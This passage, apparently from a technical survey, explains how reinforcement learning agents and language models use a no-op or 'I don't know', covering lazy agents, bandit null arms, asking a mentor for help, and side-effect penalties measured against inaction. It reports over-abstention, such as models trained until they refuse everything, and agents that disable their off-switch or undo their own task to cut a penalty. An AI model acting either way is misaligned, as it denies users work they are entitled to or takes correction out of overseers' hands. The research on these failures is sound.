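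The policy beat the sign of the margin on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, for all ten models and two larger ones, by 6.9 points on average. A simple weighted sum of the same contributions gained 10.6 of the original 12.2 points, so most of the benefit came from reading the components separately instead of relying on their total.

The study covers only questions that a model should decline because nobody could answer them from the information given. The question about Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer, which the model lacks. It is not yet known whether the same components determine how a model responds to that kind of question.

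## The no-op action in reinforcement learning

Replying "I don't know" usually ends a language model's work on a question, but a robot that waits for a second must then choose again. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy, including when to use the no-op, by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent chooses well afterwards, an action is worth

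Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. The no-op has its own reward and its own transition probabilities, and its value comes from the same formula.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a target cell. It starts there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it has a null action, it can stay and earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If it must move at every step, the best it can do is step off and back again. It then earns a reward only on every other step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, which is nearly half less than it would earn by staying.

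A robot that does nothing may still move. If the target is on a slope and the idle robot rolls off half the time, doing nothing on the target and driving back after each slip has a value of 6.90. If the robot rolls off every time, the no-op is worth no more than moving, and the robot would need a different action to stay put, such as applying a brake.

### Why agents act too much

An agent can have a no-op and still rarely use it. *Q-learning*, a common training method, estimates Q from experience. After each step, it adjusts the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. That highest estimate tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors from any source can cause this. It also reports that DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural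 network, substantially overestimated values in some Atari video games.

On the target cell, staying is worth 10, while stepping off and coming straight back is worth 9.1. Suppose the robot can stay or move in four directions, and its estimates of the five actions' values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 10.55, although no action is worth more than 10. One of the four moves has the highest estimate 54% of the time, so the robot leaves the target more often than it stays.

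In 2010, Hado van Hasselt addressed this problem with *double Q-learning*, which keeps two sets of estimates. One set is used to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example, the estimated value then averages 9.51, which matches the true average value of the chosen actions. But the robot still leaves the target 54% of the time, because it chooses using one noisy set of estimates. Double Q-learning stops the error from spreading to the values of earlier states, but the robot needs more accurate estimates to make better choices on the target itself.

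The version for neural networks, Double DQN, adjusts its estimates towards

r + γ Q(s′, argmax_a Q(s′, a; θ); θ⁻),

as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. Here r is the reward, θ stands for the current network, which picks the action, and θ⁻ for an older copy, which evaluates it. The copy probably shares many of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

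Overestimation can favour either action or the no-op, because the no-op's value also depends on the highest estimate in the next state. The robot will move too much if the estimates are noisier in the places it reaches by moving, and may stay too long if they are noisier where it stands.

A simpler cause of excess activity is that the reward often doesn't penalize actions. While a robot waits for a door to open, it may earn the same reward whether it stands still or drives in circles. If five actions, including the no-op, are equally good and their value estimates are equally noisy, the no-op has the highest estimate only a fifth of the time. Driving in circles drains the battery, but the agent has no reason to avoid it unless the reward penalizes battery use.

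### Lazy agents

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, add a "lazy" action to an ordinary Markov decision process. The lazy action lets a default policy choose for one step, and the agent receives a penalty η whenever it overrides the default by taking any other action. The lazy action is a no-op if the default is to stand still, but the default can also be a hand-written program or random button presses.

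The agent decides by comparing η with the *lazy gap*,

G(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) under the default policy.

The gap measures how much the agent gains by choosing the action itself for one step, with future penalties included in Q. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best policy takes control when G(s) exceeds η and takes the lazy action otherwise. Standard training methods can learn this policy because the new problem is still a Markov decision process.

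Suppose the default is to stand still and the robot is one cell away from its target. Standing there forever is worth 0 and moving back is worth 9 − η, so the robot should move if η is below 9. From n cells away it must pay the penalty n times, and the trip is worthwhile only if

η < 0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

With η = 1, the robot should return from up to six cells away and otherwise stay where it is. If the true penalty for moving is less than 1, some of that inaction is over-abstention.

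Jacq and colleagues also derive the range in which η has an effect. If η is above the largest lazy gap under the default policy, the agent never takes control. Designers can estimate this limit because they have the default policy. The lower limit, below which the agent always takes control, is harder to find because it depends on the best policy for the original problem.

In one test, an agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges, losing 100 points if it fell in and gaining 1 point at the goal. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges. For any penalty in the useful range, the best policy took control only on the bridges.

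Another test shows how sensitive the results can be to η. An agent could fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, or take an apple worth a tenth as much. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning mostly took the apple. With random moves as the default, the agent kept exploring and learned to reach the treasure when η was 0.03, but never took control when η was 0.05.

On Atari games, again with a random default, lazy agents took control at moments that make sense to a person, such as just before the ball reached the paddle in Breakout. In Gravitar, they scored almost as high as DQN while controlling less than 10% of steps. In Zaxxon, they reached 80% of DQN's score while controlling less than 30%. In Frostbite, they doubled DQN's score at low penalties, probably because the random moves helped them explore.

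These results are averages of only three runs. A score of 0% on this scale means no points, not the score of random play, so part of each percentage may come from the default policy. The agents also pressed random buttons when they were "lazy", so the experiments indicate how often a careful choice matters in these games, which is different from how often an agent could safely do nothing.

### Paying for each action

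Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, study agents that pay a cost for every action except the no-op, such as a transaction fee or fuel. The value of a state is then the larger of two quantities:

V(s) = max{ best action's value − its cost, R(s, 0) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, 0) V(s′) },

where 0 stands for the no-op. An ordinary agent with a zero action could in principle learn the same policy. Mguni and colleagues argue that this is inefficient, because in every state the agent must search the whole set of actions to discover that it should take none.

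The problem is worst when actions are continuous. Suppose a car can choose any acceleration from −1 to 1 and receives a fixed penalty at each step unless it chooses exactly 0. A policy that draws its acceleration from a bell curve will almost never draw exactly 0, so it is penalized at nearly every step.

Their method, LICRA, trains one policy to choose actions and another to decide whether to act.

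1. The first policy proposes an action.
2. The second policy decides whether to carry it out.
3. If it does, the agent receives the reward minus the cost. If not, the agent does nothing for one step and receives whatever reward follows.
4. The second policy learns from every step, and the first only from the steps on which the agent acted.

Mguni and colleagues proved that a Q-learning version converges to the best combination of the two policies. They also tested neural-network versions against PPO and SAC, two standard training methods. The table shows average final scores, which are comparable only within a row.

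| Task | PPO | LICRA with PPO | SAC | LICRA with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing with transaction fees | 19.6 | 26.4 | – | – |
| Driving with a cost for accelerating or braking | 0.24 | 2.63 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Landing a spacecraft with a cost for each action | 49.8 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 98.0 |

The PPO columns give the cleaner comparison, because "LICRA with SAC" uses SAC only to decide whether to act and PPO to choose the action. The largest relative gain is in driving, where acceleration is continuous, although that result is based on five runs. In the investment task, doing nothing was one of three actions, so plain PPO could select it easily, but LICRA still scored about a third higher.

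A limit on the number of actions gives the agent another reason to wait. Suppose a space probe has fuel for one more manoeuvre. Using the fuel today would earn a reward of 5, but tomorrow has a 50% chance of bringing an opportunity worth 20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, saving the fuel is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9, so the probe should do nothing today.

Mguni and colleagues handle such limits by adding the number of remaining actions to the state. The count falls by one whenever the agent acts, and a penalty applies if it drops below zero. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by exceeding the limit. The agent can then learn to be more selective as fewer actions remain.

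### Null arms

A *multi-armed bandit* is a decision problem with only one state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and learns their average rewards by trying them. Its *regret* is how much less total reward it earns than the best choices would have earned.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) studies a bandit problem in which each arm also uses up limited resources, such as money or stock. Many algorithms for this problem include a *null arm*, which skips a round, earning nothing and using no resource except time.

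The agent knows the null arm's value exactly, while it has to estimate the others. The algorithm in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) deliberately scores each uncertain arm at the top of its plausible range, so that it will try arms it knows little about. The score can exceed the true average by up to

√(C/N) + C/N,

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the arm and C is 3 times the logarithm of arms × resources × rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 10 arms, 2 resources and 10,000 rounds, this margin is 0.97 after 100 tries and 0.23 after 1,000. For the null arm it is always zero. The agent will therefore often choose a poor arm over skipping early on, which is over-commitment in that round but gives it information for later ones.

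*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* points out that the null arm is not needed in its setting, because whenever an algorithm picks it, one can rerun the algorithm until it picks another arm. This does not work if skipping a round lets the budget build up. In *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), total spending at any point must stay within a fixed allowance for each round so far, so an agent may need to save before using an expensive arm. If the allowance is 0.3 per round and the best arm costs 0.5, the agent can use that arm in 60% of rounds and the null arm in the other 40%.

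An agent that skips a round learns nothing about the other arms. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (2024) studies a different null option, in which the agent picks an arm but can decline its reward before seeing it. The agent still observes what the reward would have been, as an investor might track a share's price without buying it. Declining earns a fixed reward in one version of the problem and adds a fixed regret c in the other.

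Suppose c is 0.1, the best arm pays 0.8 on average and a doubtful one pays 0.5. Trying the doubtful arm normally adds 0.3 to the average regret, but declining its reward reduces this to 0.1. Once the agent is confident which arm is best, it should accept that arm's rewards. In the fixed-reward version it may keep declining them, because a guaranteed 0.9 is more than an average of 0.8.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

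Reinforcement learning agents also need to predict what their actions will do, and they can abstain from those predictions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework for this, called KWIK. For each input in a series, the learner must either give a prediction within ε of the truth or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then sees the correct output or a noisy observation of it. A single inaccurate prediction counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on how many times the learner answers "I don't know".

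The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the inputs. This matters because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so the situations do not come from a fixed distribution. But the guarantee requires the true rule to belong to the set of hypotheses that the learner starts with.

If the set of hypotheses H is finite and the observations contain no errors, the learner can say "I don't know" unless all the remaining hypotheses agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener later used the same rule for classifiers. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues use the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another always prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner can identify the pair after at most 89 abstentions. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024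 abstentions.

Noise makes abstention more frequent. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε, the learner needs

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

observations. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is 185. In a Markov decision process with n states and m actions, the learner can treat each combination of state, action and next state as a separate coin. The number of abstentions then grows in proportion to n²m/ε², times a logarithm. For 100 states and 4 actions, that means 40,000 coins.

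Forbidding errors can force a learner to abstain far more often. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when every condition on an unknown list, drawn from n possible conditions, holds. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" when unsure and will make at most n + 1 errors. A KWIK learner may need a number of abstentions proportional to 2^(n/2), which is about a million for n = 40. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes to reduce their abstentions. Its general method works for any finite set of hypotheses but is slow.

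An agent's response after outputting "I don't know" depends on the task. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly travels between two points and has so far taken only the middle of three routes, which has a cost of 13. A learner that fills the gaps in its data with a guess might estimate the top route's cost at 14 and never try it, although the true cost is 12. A KWIK learner detects that it has no information about one section of the top route. It provisionally assumes that section has zero cost, tries the route and finds that its cost is lower.

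This optimism is sensible when a wrong turn wastes only one trip, but it would be a bad policy for a robot at the top of a staircase, where a wrong move could make it fall.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of why trial and error can fail. In one environment, action A earns 1 at every step, while taking action B even once leaves the agent in a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. A second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot find out without risking a trap. A no-op helps only if waiting is safe, and even then the agent learns nothing about which action to take.

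Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate an action to an advisor and observe the action and its result. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take a best action with more than some minimum probability. It can otherwise be quite poor. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would stay out of traps but might earn little reward, so the agent must also learn when to act for itself.

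The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and discards any whose probability becomes too low. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

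With a discount factor γ, the agent plans about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that the agent's total regret, measured against the best possible policy, grows no faster than h^(3/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly as h^(1/4). For h = 10,000, these factors are 1,000 and 10, but the full formulas multiply them by large numbers. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor that chooses well at least a tenth of the time, the factor of 10 for delegations becomes about 5,600, not counting a further unspecified constant. The result is therefore more informative about how delegation slows down over very long periods than about how often a real agent would delegate. It also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

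*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows an unlimited number of situations. In its model, each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. A low average risk is not enough, because a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps leaves almost no chance of getting through them all. The agent's total added risk, relative to a human mentor's, must therefore approach zero as the number of steps grows.

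They first show that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their positive result needs two further assumptions.

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action was safe for a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, it should be nearly as safe for a 3 mm spot. The possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the situations.
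- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and a learner could predict the mentor's choices with few errors if errors were harmless. For some sets, this also requires that the situations do not concentrate too heavily in a few places.

Under these conditions, both the added risk and the rate of questions approach zero.

An agent could meet this standard by avoiding catastrophe and achieving little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to reward in Markov decision processes. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. At each step, the agent does the following.

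1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It finds the nearest state in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than T^(−1/(n+1)) away, or no such state exists, the situation is unfamiliar. The agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
4. It also asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), to improve its predictions.

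The agent's regret and its number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero, though very slowly when n is large. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks at random, excluding its questions about unfamiliar situations.

| Dimensions | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
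|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A robot that applied this method directly to camera images would ask questions almost constantly, because each image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs. If two states look alike to the agent but differ in a way that matters, the agent will act without asking.

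Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mediocre advisor because its regret is measured against the best policy. The 2025 guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor stops a warehouse robot whenever anyone is in sight, an agent that learns to do the same has no regret by this measure, no matter how much work it leaves undone.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, tested a milder version of the problem, in which a person can undo the agent's mistake and the agent can learn from it. They trained simulated agents on control tasks where an agent could get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the agent enters one anyway. It needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods.

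## Doing nothing as the baseline for side effects

The no-op is an action with a value of its own, but designers also use it as a baseline. They compare what happens when an agent acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This comparison helps them discourage *side effects*, changes that the agent's task did not require.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would have to foresee every other kind of damage too. A general penalty for changing the world relative to some baseline avoids the need to foresee each kind.

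### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an action's effect by how much it changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designers supply n auxiliary goals, and the agent learns a value Q_i(s, a) for each one, which estimates how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s. The agent's reward then becomes

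R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the form in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The 2019 version adds up the differences and divides them by the sum of the no-op's values.

For the robot and the vase, the two auxiliary goals might be putting flowers in the vase and reaching a charging point. For simplicity, the table treats each route as a single action.

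| Action | Value for flowers | Value for charging | Penalty before λ | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Walk around the vase | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The penalty for walking through the vase is (|0 − 8| + |7 − 6|)/2 = 4.5. With λ = 1, that route is worth 0.5 and the detour 3.5, so the robot takes the detour. It does so for any λ between 0.25 and 8. With a smaller λ it breaks the vase, and with a larger λ it stands still, which is over-abstention.

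The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers really care about. Breaking or blocking things tends to make many goals harder to achieve, so protecting a few arbitrary goals often protects others too. In one of the 2019 tests, about five randomly generated goals were enough.

The formula also penalises improvements, such as the robot getting closer to its charger. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from preventing their own shutdown. If operators are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But a penalty on all change would also discourage an agent running a chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid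 Negative Side Effects*.

### Three baselines

"What would have happened otherwise" can mean several things once an agent has been acting for a while. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing for the current step only.

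The starting state works well as a baseline in a room where nothing moves except the agent. But if a conveyor belt in a restaurant is carrying sushi to a hungry customer, the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is because the customer would eat the sushi, and that would count as a change from the starting state. The agent loses this incentive if the baseline is instead what would have happened had it done nothing since the start, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

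But using inaction since the start as the baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. If the penalty for this is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt finishes with 35. It can keep nearly all of the 50 by collecting the reward, putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Researchers call it *offsetting* when an agent undoes its own effects to reduce the penalty.

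Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the incentive to put the vase back. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing at that moment. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs no further penalty unless it puts the vase back.

A one-step comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one where the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

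### Gridworld and SafeLife experiments

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or blocking a pallet that was on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
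| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, inaction for the current step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests, so the penalty caused the failures in those columns. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in 2018. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while AUP with the starting state as its baseline scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the behaviour to avoid.

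The AUP agents in the table worked under favourable conditions. They planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, while a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers also chose the penalty strength for each test using the true performance score, which designers would not have in practice.

SafeLife is a harder test, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to measure progress on side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for adding or removing certain cells, but its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted.

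In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with PPO, with and without the AUP penalty. The penalty's baseline was doing nothing for the current step, and its single auxiliary goal was generated automatically.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of plain PPO's | Reward, compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
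| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Add cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

They also tried penalising any difference from the starting state. On two of the tasks where little changes by itself, this caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. On the last task, where the grid keeps changing, the agent usually earned nothing. All these agents were tested on the same grids they had trained on, so we can infer little about how they would do on unfamiliar ones.

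The agent's behavior depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. The default was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. A designer might start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. The risk is greatest where small disturbances grow. If moving around eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different outcome from inaction, and a λ low enough to allow movement may also allow serious damage.

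### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these penalties are zero for inaction, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a highway, where the car will probably crash if the controller stops sending commands. Doing nothing from the start is no safer if the agent took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. This is the reverse of zugzwang, where passing would be best but the rules forbid it.

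When doing nothing would be dangerous, the penalty also fails to discourage other side effects that inaction would have caused. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

The result is worse with absolute differences, as in AUP. Suppose the auxiliary goals are serving the coffee and reaching the airport, and both are worth 0 after a crash. Careful steering keeps both at 10, for a penalty of (10 + 10)/2 = 10. Steering that spills the coffee leaves values of 0 and 10, for a lower penalty of 5. Doing nothing leads to the crash but never incurs a penalty, so with a large enough λ it becomes the best action.

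An agent can also put itself in a position where it has to keep acting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 5. With inaction for the current step as the baseline, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because doing nothing afterwards would let the vase break. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door does not remove the first penalty. If the penalty uses absolute differences, closing the door adds another 5, because an intact vase now differs from the baseline.

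If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent would still be at home and the vase intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline for that reason, although it is the one that led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Offsetting is helpful when it cleans up after a step towards the goal, such as opening a door, and harmful when it undoes the goal itself. Lindner and colleagues argue that neither baseline distinguishes helpful offsetting from harmful offsetting.

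One proposed fix is to keep inaction since the start as the baseline but reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done. If the agent received a reward of 2 per step while the vase was safe, that would outweigh the penalty of 1, and the agent would leave the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that such rewards may also outweigh the penalty for real damage, and that many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing also has a reason to resist being switched off.

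The simulated futures have a similar flaw, because in them the agent does nothing after its current action. A robot that jumps would be judged as if it made no attempt to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would really do next.

### Choosing a safe default

The baseline could be a safe policy instead of literal inaction. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road". Under this baseline the coffee stays in its cup, so spilling it counts as a side effect. But someone has to design a policy for each kind of task, and it has to be safe from every state the agent might reach. Pulling over, for example, may be sensible on a quiet road but dangerous in a tunnel. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design such a policy, but that this takes time and is not always feasible.

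In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that the baseline need not be safe, because it is meant to represent what happens by default. If the default outcome is bad, the agent did not cause it, so it does not count as a side effect. This argument is convincing for the sushi, which the customer would have eaten anyway. It is less convincing for the car, which has no other driver because the agent took the wheel.

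In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a definition that handles the car example better. They compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on, so the human is still driving and the coffee is still in its cup. But the agent would have to predict how the human would have driven, which becomes harder the longer the agent has been in control.

Delegating to a human can also serve as the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against the expected performance of one that always delegates to a human. For an agent driving on a highway, this standard is safe only if the human has time to take over.

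In medicine, the natural comparison may be another treatment rather than no treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which designers can specify in advance or take from a baseline policy. For surgery on a patient with early-stage disease, the reference could be a less invasive treatment.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the null action from the safe default. It uses the null action to decide whether an action has side effects. The safe default is the available action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to as little as possible. For example, an agent about to send an email might save a draft instead. A contract fixes the default in advance so that the operator cannot see the charge for an action and then pick the default that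 minimizes it.

Some designs use inaction only for comparison. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to an assistant that cannot observe everything. In the one-round version, the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. The penalty compares its choice with an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it was. This avoids the problem of the crashing car, but only by assuming a world that stands still, which is unrealistic for traffic.

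In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the baseline action vary from state to state. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as theft and deception. The games don't let the player do nothing, so the baseline in each state was the available action with the fewest violations. Five small language models scored each action, and the penalty was the total difference between their scores for that action and for the baseline.

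The method also adjusts λ as it runs. With a target violation rate of 10%, an avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01, so nine such steps offset the increase from one violation. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

| Rule | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
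| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about as much reward. Always taking the baseline action reduced the reward by about a third. That policy's violation rate was 0% by definition, because Overman and Bayati counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option. If every available action involved theft, the one with the fewest violations would still count as harmless.

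## What happens when abstention is trained as an action

A strong enough penalty on side effects can leave an agent doing nothing, and using rewards to train a language model to abstain carries a similar risk. The model writes several replies to each question, and a grader scores them. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" usually earns 0. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. By Chow's rule, the model should ideally answer when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for L = 1 and 82% for L = 4.5.

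GRPO, a common training method, compares replies to the same question. It normalises each reply's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two replies, a wrong answer and "I don't know". If everything except a correct answer gets −1, the two replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" gets 0 instead, its normalised reward is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

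### Gains from rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way with L = 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions paired with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining earns −1, like an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
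| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, training cut the model's errors by more than half and increased its correct answers. Without retrieved documents, the improvement came almost entirely from abstention. Across four sets of questions, Llama's errors fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

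Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above the threshold (1 + r)/2. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

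| Reward for abstaining | Threshold implied | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it could abstain. Training with a reward of 0.3 removed about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 correct ones. Granite answered no questions at that reward. It was probably abstaining too much, because at a reward of 0 it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

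The opposite problem arose on open-ended mathematics questions. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so there were hardly any "I don't know" replies for the training to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained.

### How the collapse happens

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how a model can end up refusing everything. In their analysis, a model answers a question with probability

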